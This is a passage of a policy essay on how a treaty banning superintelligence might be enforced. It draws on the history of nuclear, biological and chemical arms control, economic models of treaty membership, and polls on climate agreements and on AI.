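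Sanctions also give violators a reason to hide, though a weaker one. The drafters could reduce the problem by promising that nobody would use force against a government that reported its own violation, stopped the run and admitted inspectors. Some governments might abuse this by cheating until they were about to be caught and then confessing, but the other governments would still have stopped the project and learned how it worked.

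### Would governments that understood the danger cheat?

MIRI argues that shared belief in the danger would make most of these threats unnecessary. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares' book, answers "Not if they understand the threat." A leader who expects superintelligence to kill everyone gains nothing by building it first. In the model, *G* would be negative, so no threat would be needed to deter him.

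The ban would then resemble an agreement on handling emergencies at sea. Some governments might prefer different rules, but none could gain by ignoring the agreed ones, so penalties would hardly matter. Even Downs and colleagues accept that changes in ideas, technology, prices and domestic politics have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement together. They add that policymakers know little about using ideas to change what governments want.

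MIRI concedes that a reckless state might defect if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. A leader who weighed those odds by expected value would gamble unless he considered extinction more than 19 times as bad as success was good. Most people would consider it far worse. But a dictator who expected to lose power and his life anyway might not, and an optimistic scientist could persuade a more ordinary leader that the risk was only one in a thousand.

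MIRI replies that these odds are wrong and that nobody is close to being able to control superintelligence. If so, the gamble would be foolish, but deterrence depends on the odds that leaders believe. MIRI also cites North Korea, which has built nuclear weapons but not used them, as evidence that even defiant governments avoid destroying themselves. This is only partly reassuring, because North Korea could build its weapons and then decide not to use them, while a government that built an uncontrollable superintelligence might not get that choice. Nuclear-armed states have also accepted some risk of accidental war for decades because they value the protection their weapons give them.

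Belief in the danger would not remove every reason to cheat either. A leader who is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone may still suspect that a rival is less sure. If he thinks the rival will build it anyway, he will not expect his own restraint to save him, and he may convince himself that his scientists would be more careful. He would need inspections to reassure him, but not a threat of punishment. Daley argues that a country expecting a lasting advantage from leading in AI would have little reason to join even a monitoring agreement, because verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

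A government's belief in the danger can also change. MIRI suggests that a delay of about eighty years might be enough to deal with superintelligence safely. That is twenty American presidential terms, during which safety research might make the risk look smaller and memories of the original alarm would fade. A government that signed out of real fear could be succeeded by one that cheats because it no longer shares that fear. Penalties would have to deter these later governments as well as those that doubted the danger from the start.

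The page acknowledges that some governments may never understand the danger, and calls for strict monitoring, enforcement and, if necessary, military force. It describes a case in which the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all believe that their survival depends on stopping superintelligence, and say so plainly. A single government that doubted the danger would probably not want to test whether they would use force. This is the most convincing case for a threat of force, because leaders who expected to die if a superintelligence project succeeded might really risk a war to prevent it.

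The threat would be believable because the most powerful governments shared the fear of advanced AI. If they only half believed in the danger, a clause on air strikes would not convince them, and Ruritania could reasonably expect them to settle for sanctions. If the president of the United States or China doubted the danger, the other governments would have to threaten a country that has enough nuclear weapons to destroy them. They would probably do better to keep trying to change that president's mind.

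## What nuclear, biological and chemical weapons control shows

In 1946 governments faced much the same choice about the atomic bomb. Only the United States had one, and the new United Nations had set up an Atomic Energy Commission to keep the technology peaceful. Between March and June, American and Soviet officials produced three plans. One had no punishment clause, one made punishment certain, and one would ban the bomb first and arrange controls afterwards.

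### Three plans for the atomic bomb

The first plan came from a committee under Dean Acheson, an American under secretary of state, and a group of consultants under David Lilienthal that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They did not trust inspectors to police reactors that belonged to national governments. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that a prohibition that relied only on good faith and policing would itself "tend to stimulate and encourage surreptitious evasions". It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, so anyone else found running one would obviously be breaking the rules.

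The committee left out enforcement because it did not want to suggest that it mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. But the authority would have spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, others would still have theirs. In Iklé's terms this was a restorative measure. A violator would gain a short lead in a new arms race and would not be punished.

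President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the UN. Baruch kept the international authority but left more of the mining to private companies and added punishment for violations. In his speech of 14 June, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for five kinds of violation, from possessing a bomb to running a dangerous plant without a licence. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. He let governments decide how severe the penalties should be. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that the penalties could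 have included an atomic attack.

Baruch also argued that nobody would have faith in a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb. He said governments had tried simply renouncing weapons before and failed.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed such a treaty. Its members would promise not to make or use atomic weapons. They would also destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violators. Only the United States had any stocks. Gromyko wanted to discuss controls later and to keep the veto "in any circumstances", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

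The newspaper report *Soviet’s Proposal* records that the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered by listing earlier bans that had failed, including those on poisoned wells and explosive projectiles. At the end of July Gromyko said that his critics had misunderstood him. He expected the Security Council to impose sanctions on violators if necessary, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The Soviet Union could still have vetoed any sanctions against itself.

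### How much the punishment clause mattered

At the end of December the commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council, so the plan had no chance of taking effect.

The two sides argued about punishment. Delegates applauded Baruch's speech but privately called his veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, thought the clause was also pointless. If a country broke the treaty, he argued, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including declaring war, however anyone voted in the Council. Baruch defended the clause for months. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant, and suggest that he had little room to compromise because he had oversold the issue to the American public.

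A softer plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes documents from Stalin's files that show some change in the Soviet position. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Those bodies would have been part of the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Holloway does not take this as proof that Stalin wanted an agreement. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

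American officials were not much keener. Many wanted the bomb to protect Europe from the larger Soviet army, and they expected to keep their monopoly for years. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and let the United States keep making bombs until the whole system was working. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its two cards, the secrecy of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress, before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. Inspectors might also have found targets in the Soviet Union for American bombers.

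Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. They think success would have required a very different world, perhaps one in which Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had equal forces. They also warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty even for humanity's good. That explanation fits Stalin but leaves out how little Washington initially offered to give up. Moscow probably refused for reasons other than punishment, though punishment gave it a good argument for refusing.

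Some Americans wanted to enforce the Baruch Plan without Soviet consent. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the plan. Several generals also favoured preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten it. Truman never tried to impose the plan by force. He had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 a year later, and his planners did not know where to drop them. The public was tired of war, and the Red Army could have overrun much of Europe in response. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence officers.

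### A ban without inspectors

Later negotiators sometimes avoided the problem of inspection by banning less. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole category of weapon but has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

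The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, on diseases that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention the next year but could not prove it. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

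Inspectors might have exposed the Soviet biological weapons program earlier, although germs are easier to hide than reactors and many of the fermenters used to grow them can also make vaccines. A punishment clause seems less likely to have stopped the program. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described what he had seen. The British and American governments then pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, mostly in private, because they did not want to weaken a reformer with whom they were ending the Cold War. Since they were reluctant even to accuse him in public, they would not have bombed Soviet laboratories.

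Russia is the only country to have taken a formal complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention to the Security Council. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a biological weapons programme and asked for an investigation, but only China voted with it.

### From an inspector's report to sanctions

The NPT doesn't authorise force either. Its non-nuclear members accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If the agency's board finds a violation, the IAEA's statute requires the board to report it to the Security Council, which then decides what to do. But the board can still delay the report. According to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), the board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 and then put off the report three times.

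In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, and North Korea refused to let them examine two waste sites. The agency's board reported it to the Security Council in April 1993. The Council, with China abstaining, only called on North Korea to cooperate. The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor complex at Yongbyon in 1994 but feared a war that could devastate Seoul. It instead negotiated a deal that offered fuel oil and a promise of new reactors in return for a freeze on plutonium production, which lasted eight years.

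The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council did not impose broad sanctions until then, more than 13 years after the board's first report. North Korea then carried out five more tests. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

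Such delays would be too long under a treaty on superintelligence, since Ruritania's hidden chips could reach the training limit within weeks. But North Korea is an unusual case. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. Many countries never wanted the bomb. Others, such as South Korea and Taiwan, gave up secret programmes because the United States, which they relied on for protection, pressed them to.

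The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that researchers underestimate how well sanctions work because they study only those that governments have imposed. A country that would suffer badly from sanctions tends not to start a weapons programme, so sanctions fall mainly on countries that were willing to bear them. If the same is true of AI, the threat of losing access to chips might deter most countries other than China before anyone noticed that they were interested in building banned systems.

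Iran's case moved faster at first. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December, according to *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* (2026) by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. NIAC adds that separate American sanctions isolated Iran's economy much more than the Council's did. In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to accept closer inspections.

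The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran came close to the veto-proof enforcement Baruch wanted. If one of the main parties complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia could not use its veto to protect Iran. The United States left the agreement in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. Britain, France and Germany brought the sanctions back in September 2025. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions, but they refused to recognise them, and the agreement could not make them cooperate.

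### Syria's chemical weapons

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. Its hardest test was Syria. In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. President Obama threatened to bomb Syria, and within weeks Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to join the convention and hand over its chemical weapons.

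The Security Council endorsed the plan in Resolution 2118. It decided that if Syria failed to comply, or anyone in Syria used chemical weapons, it would impose measures under Chapter VII. This is probably the closest a modern disarmament agreement has come to a written promise of punishment. But the Council would have to pass another resolution before doing anything, and Russia could veto it.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships had removed them all by June 2014, and the United States destroyed the most dangerous ones aboard one of its own ships. Air strikes could not have destroyed that much as safely. A threat of force that no treaty had authorised probably helped get the inspectors in, which is good evidence for the view that threats and inspections work together.

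But Syria had not declared everything, and inspectors kept finding gaps in its account. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and a joint investigation by the UN and the convention's inspectors held the Syrian government responsible. That February, Russia and China had vetoed sanctions over earlier attacks. In November Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate, and their work ended.

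After the Khan Shaykhun attack, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it said the attack had come from. In April 2018, after dozens of people died in an attack on Douma, American, British and French forces struck three sites they linked to the chemical programme. The US government said it was deterring further use of chemical weapons. The British government claimed a right to use force to relieve extreme humanitarian suffering, a right few other states accept. Russia asked the UN Security Council to condemn the 2018 strikes, but only China and Bolivia voted with it.

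The strikes may have made Syria more careful about using sarin, since investigators have not confirmed another attack on the scale of Khan Shaykhun. But the strikes did not reveal the hidden part of the programme. After President Assad fell in December 2024, a new government let in the inspectors' organisation. That access led the organisation to report that more than 100 sites might have been involved, far more than Syria had declared.

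### When governments bombed nuclear programmes

Other governments have attacked nuclear programmes directly, without a treaty that allowed it.

| Attack | Attackers' justification | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Israel claimed self-defence against future Iraqi bombs | The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel in Resolution 487 |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | The United States and Britain said that Iraq had kept banned weapons and broken UN resolutions | Most Council members would not endorse the war, and the UN Secretary-General later called it illegal |
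| Reactor in eastern Syria, 2007 | Israel did not publicly acknowledge the attack until 2018 | Very few governments protested |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel said that Iran was close to a bomb, and the United States said it was helping to defend Israel | Russia and China condemned the attacks, while leading Western governments backed Israel's right to defend itself |
| Iran, from February 2026 | The United States said that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon | Iran called it aggression, and the IAEA's board later reported Iran to the Security Council |

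Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it started operating, so Iraq could not use it to make plutonium. But French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been watching the reactor, and Iraq had no well-organised plan to build a bomb. After the attack, Saddam Hussein started a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack had turned a drifting effort into a determined one. Defenders of the attack reply that Saddam might otherwise have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nobody can rule that out, but the enrichment programme he started after the attack had brought him within a few years of one.

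In 1991 American and allied forces bombed Iraq for almost six weeks but missed much of its secret weapons programme because they didn't know about it. Inspectors found it after the war. The ceasefire terms, backed by an embargo and the threat of more bombing, required Iraq to let the inspectors destroy what they found.

They seem to have succeeded. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators searched Iraq for more than a year, found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The United States and Britain had gone to war to stop that programme, and the war killed well over 100,000 people. Some supporters of the war credit it with persuading Libya to give up its own nuclear programme in December 2003. But Libya had been talking to the West for years, and a ship intercepted that October had exposed its purchase of centrifuge parts. North Korean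 officials have since pointed to the overthrow of Libya's leader in 2011 as a reason to keep their weapons.

The Syrian attack is the clearest success. Israel destroyed a reactor that North Korea had helped to build, and no public evidence shows that Syria ever replaced it. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor and reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. Conditions were unusually good for Israel. Syria had one reactor, needed foreign help to build it, and collapsed into civil war four years after the attack. Israel's silence also allowed Assad to deny that there had been a reactor, and so to avoid retaliating. The public statement that the MIRI drafts require would make such a denial harder.

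### Iran after the bombing

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance over uranium traces at undeclared sites. The United States joined nine days later. In March, the US director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, though its stock of enriched uranium was growing.

The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known enrichment plants, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. President Trump said the programme had been "obliterated". In an early assessment that leaked to the press, American intelligence estimated a delay of a few months. American officials later claimed a delay of up to two years, according to TRT World's *After suspending cooperation with IAEA, what’s next for Iran*.

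Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the attacks, so nobody has been able to check its stock of enriched uranium. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency used to verify this near-weapons-grade stock every week, according to Antena 3's *Iranul plănuiește retragerea din tratatul care interzice producerea de noi arme nucleare* (2026). It believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site.

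Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA within weeks of the attacks. It reached a preliminary understanding about inspections in September 2025 but abandoned it in November, after the European countries restored the UN sanctions and the IAEA's board demanded immediate access. Newsmax's *Iran Backs Out of Deal Allowing Nuclear Inspections* (2025), citing the New York Times, adds that Iran would negotiate with Washington only if it received compensation and a guarantee against further attacks. American officials refused both.

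On 28 February 2026, about eight months after Trump had declared Iran's nuclear programme obliterated, the United States and Israel attacked the country again, including its nuclear facilities. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against the report and can veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works on preventing wars, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

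In November Trump said the war was effectively over militarily. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that economic pressure had removed the need for more attacks, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The same article describes a confidential IAEA report on an enrichment plant near Isfahan. Iran had mentioned the plant to the agency before the first attacks, but inspectors have never visited it and don't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

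Iran was still a party to the NPT at the beginning of December 2026, although its parliament had been considering a proposal to withdraw. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran, reports the country's latest reasons for keeping inspectors out. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed sites until it condemned the bombing. Iran's diplomats in Vienna said attackers could use the inspectors' information to choose targets. The editorial dismisses both reasons as excuses and argues that openness is the best protection against attack. But Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment plants in June 2025, when Iran was admitting inspectors to them.

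The attacks must have reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium, and as far as anyone knows it has not built a bomb. Supporters of the strikes can fairly cite this. However, Bloomberg reported in summer 2026, citing an IAEA document, that the risk of secret weapons work was higher than before the February attacks. Iran probably has far fewer working centrifuges than in 2025, but foreign governments know much less about what it is doing with them.

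### How far the comparison with AI goes

None of the treaties had a clause like the one in the MIRI drafts, so these cases don't test how such a clause would work. Baruch's plan never took effect, and the promise in Resolution 2118 depended on another vote. These cases offer more evidence about inspections and force than about whether to write force into a treaty.

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that bombing and inspection interfere with each other. Iraq's secret programme ended when inspectors could enter, backed by serious threats, and Syria surrendered 1,300 tonnes of chemicals before anyone attacked. Iran was bombed while inspectors were still working there, and its government then shut them out of the most important sites. If the parties to an AI treaty bombed a declared data centre, other governments would have reason to doubt that declaring theirs had been wise. The treaty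 could reduce this problem by protecting declared sites from attack as long as inspectors could enter them freely, and by reserving force for hidden sites or for governments that had expelled the inspectors.

Bombing has also worked best against a programme that depended on one large building, as Syria's did on its reactor. A big data centre is a similar target, but the AI model it produces is much harder to destroy than plutonium. The IAEA has lost track of several hundred kilograms of Iran's uranium, but Iran would still have to enrich it further and build it into weapons, whereas anyone with enough chips can run a copy of a finished AI model.

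The world has lived with North Korea's nuclear weapons for twenty years, but it might get no second chance if a superintelligence escaped human control. Supporters of early force can therefore argue that the nuclear record understates the danger of waiting. But that record also includes the invasion of Iraq, where governments acted on a confident but mistaken belief about a danger they could not see. Foreign intelligence services would find the abilities of an unfinished AI model at least as hard to judge.

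Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, few people earned money from it, and everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima. Private companies build most AI, and the world economy already uses it. Extra nuclear weapons also become less useful once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being an advantage. Daley adds that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equal and vulnerable, which a race for a lasting AI monopoly may not allow.

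Even the successful weapons bans may be poor guides to a ban on advanced AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers giving up developing a powerful military technology without a ready substitute. The United States abandoned biological weapons in 1969 partly because it had nuclear ones. Superintelligence has no comparable substitute, though a government that thought superintelligence was deadly might not want a substitute.

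Governments have bombed only a handful of nuclear programmes, and they chose which ones. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries bombed them. American officials considered attacking the Soviet programme in the 1940s, China's in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, and each time they held back. No country has bombed a nuclear-armed country to stop it from developing a weapon, and the two countries most likely to build superintelligence first, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

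## How enforcement terms affect support from governments and publics

The United States and China would have to join a ban willingly, because no one could force two nuclear-armed states to sign. Enforcement terms therefore affect which states join as well as which comply. Economists and political scientists have studied this effect in treaties on trade, climate and arms, where penalties seem to have kept some governments out and brought others in.

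### Wide membership or demanding duties

The economist Scott Barrett has argued since the 1990s that negotiators usually have to choose between wide membership and demanding obligations. No world government exists to make states join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty lasts only if it is what Barrett calls self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

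Suppose ten identical countries can each give up a dangerous activity. A country that gives it up loses 2.5 but makes all ten countries, including itself, better off by 1. If all ten give it up, each gains 7.5 overall. But any one of them could then do better by leaving if the others stayed, because it would avoid the loss of 2.5 and give up a benefit of only 1. Three countries can sustain an agreement if each promises to give up the activity only while the other two do. Each gains 0.5, and a member that left would lose that gain because the other two would resume the activity. A fourth country would not join, since it would lose 2.5 and gain only 1 by doing so.

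Negotiators could attract the other seven by asking for less, since the first steps are often the least burdensome. If each country loses 0.2 by complying with a mild duty, and its compliance gives every one of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 0.25, then all ten would accept the duty. But each would end up only 2.3 better off, instead of 7.5 under the stricter duty. Downs and colleagues suspected that many treaties with good compliance records were mild in this way.

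Barrett's exception is a trade penalty, and his best-known example is the Montreal Protocol. In the earlier example of the demanding treaty, a newcomer loses 1.5 by joining. Suppose an outsider also loses 0.3 for each member that refuses to trade with it. It then loses only 0.9 by staying out of a treaty with three members, so nobody else joins, but it loses 1.8 once there are six, so a seventh country joins and the rest follow. Members also lose trade, which would raise the number of members needed. With too few members, the penalty makes them poorer without bringing anyone else in, so the treaty should take effect only once enough countries have ratified it.

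An AI treaty might reach its tipping point with few members, because few countries control the supply of advanced chips. A dozen members without chip factories would add little pressure. But the penalty would be much less effective against China, which makes its own chips, and would have almost no effect on the United States.

A military clause doesn't give countries the same incentive to join as a trade penalty does. A trade penalty applies only to outsiders, whereas Article XII of the MIRI drafts allows strikes on members and outsiders alike. A country with no interest in superintelligence would face about the same small risk of a mistaken attack whether or not it joined, but joining would commit it not to retaliate. It might welcome strikes on other countries' projects, but it would benefit from those even if it didn't join.

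Negotiators could also make a ban take effect only after the United States, China and other named countries had ratified it. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has a rule like this and has never come into force. It still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 countries on its list, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Weak terms can also lose supporters. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify it.

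### How often treaties contain penalties

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2014) measured how often governments agree to written penalties by checking a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection for formal punishment clauses.

| Field | Agreements in the sample | With a punishment clause |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 47 (46%) |
| Human rights | 41 | 18 (44%) |
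| Security | 47 | 8 (17%) |
| Environment | 43 | 4 (9%) |

Even the 17 per cent figure for security treaties overstates how often governments accept penalties in them. Koremenos counted a right to complain to the Security Council as a punishment clause, so the figure includes the Biological Weapons Convention and the treaties on nuclear weapons on the seabed and on modifying the environment as a weapon. An AI treaty that only let members complain to the Council would count too.

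Koremenos (2016), in *Punishment provisions*, asks why security agreements contain so few penalties when cheating on them can be so dangerous. She argues that governments sometimes leave a penalty unwritten even though everyone expects it, and her main example is the NPT. To find other cases, she built a statistical model of which agreements should need a punishment clause. Agreements with a strong temptation to cheat were about 30 percentage points more likely to have one. In the earlier version of the analysis, 14 agreements lacked a clause that the model predicted, and these tended to include both democracies and autocracies. She later found that large differences in military strength also made unwritten penalties more likely.

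A treaty joining the United States, China and a hundred weaker states would have both features, so Koremenos's work suggests that it would probably leave its penalties unwritten. But the evidence is thin. Half of the 14 agreements concerned human rights, where domestic courts and campaigners may enforce the terms, and only one was a security treaty.

The sample also leaves out failed negotiations. If governments rejected a treaty because its penalties were too harsh or too weak, it never entered the UN's collection. Koremenos believes treaties often fail because their penalties are too weak. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of her book, she argues that without the right terms states "will often not even ratify".

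Governments have been more willing to accept outside monitoring. According to Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law*, 63 per cent of disarmament agreements give an intergovernmental organisation a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Data centre inspections would therefore have many precedents, though most arms inspectors visit sites owned by governments rather than private companies.

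### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name does not mean the talks are about the systems a ban would cover. The quoted passages do not mention inspections, penalties or limits on development.

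Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

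The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both his words and the Chinese state news agency's account, which mentions human control only in general terms. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held a session in November.

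BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement but did not explain what the guardrails were, and neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account confirms them. Superintelligence would be hard to ban without a definition, but the same article reported that Trump said he and Xi had discussed it without going into one.

The US and Chinese governments can both accept an incident channel and a rule about military decisions without giving up any AI system they want to build. In Barrett's terms, this is the mild treaty that everybody can join. It might lead to a stronger agreement, because officials who regularly exchange test results may come to trust each other's evidence. But three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. As long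 as Washington uses chip controls to stay ahead, Beijing will find it hard to see them as neutral penalties for breaking a shared ban.

At the Security Council, neither China nor the United States has offered to accept binding limits. In 2023 China's ambassador told the Council that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments, but he did not propose a ban. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told it that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned the Council a year later that AI could endanger everyone, but they have no vote there.

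In domestic policy, Trump has also preferred promises without penalties. On 29 September 2026 he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but no court can enforce it.

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have endorsed a treaty banning superintelligence, or the use of force to uphold one. The bills in London and Washington came from individual legislators, and neither government supports them. It is too early to say that a military clause has driven governments away, because they have not accepted a ban without one.

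### A small penalty was more popular than a large one

Voters might care more than diplomats about whether a treaty has strong enforcement terms. The best evidence comes from climate policy. *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2013) reports surveys of people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States.

The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which each person saw four pairs of imaginary climate agreements and chose one from each pair. The agreements varied randomly in six features: the cost to households, how countries shared it, the number of members, their share of world emissions, who monitored them, and the penalty for missing a target. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would choose an agreement. The polling company YouGov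 surveyed 2,500 people in the United States and 2,000 in each of the other countries.

The working paper *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012) compared support for climate cooperation with no penalty and with a low, medium or high one. For an American household, the three penalties would have come to about $11, $32 and $43 a month. People preferred a low penalty to none, but a medium penalty reduced support by 2 percentage points and a high one by 5. The low penalty clearly increased support in France and Germany, but not in Britain or the United States.

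The effect also depended on whether people cared about the problem. Among those who strongly supported climate cooperation, a low penalty raised support by about 4 points and a medium one did not reduce it. Among the rest, a medium penalty cut support by about 7 points. If opinion on AI works the same way, a strict treaty would put off the people campaigners still need to persuade, though it would please those who already fear superintelligence.

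Other features mattered more than penalties. Increasing the number of members from 20 to 160 raised support by 15 points, while doubling the cost from 0.5 to 1 per cent of national income reduced it by 10. People also preferred monitoring by an independent commission to governments monitoring themselves. Jordan (2013), in *A new approach to making climate treaties work*, reported that a better combination of features could raise American support from 29 to 47 per cent. In the other three countries, it could turn minority support into majority support.

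These figures suggest that a harsh clause could do more damage by keeping countries out than by annoying voters directly. But a few dollars a month is very different from an air strike. People may also have disliked the high penalty because they imagined paying it themselves, whereas most would not expect anyone to bomb their own country over AI.

Voters may also worry less about other countries cheating than diplomats assume. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019), in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, surveyed about 3,000 people each in China and the United States. They found that people cared about what other countries contributed, but that support for the agreement would probably survive if important countries failed to cut their emissions. Violations would test support for a ban on superintelligence more severely, because a single violator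 could defeat the ban.

### Polls on superintelligence

Polls show wide support for stopping or delaying superintelligence, although campaign groups paid for the best-known ones. In an FLI survey of 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development, which the survey described as the current situation.

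In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, 60 per cent supported outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. More, 87 per cent, supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems were safe before release.

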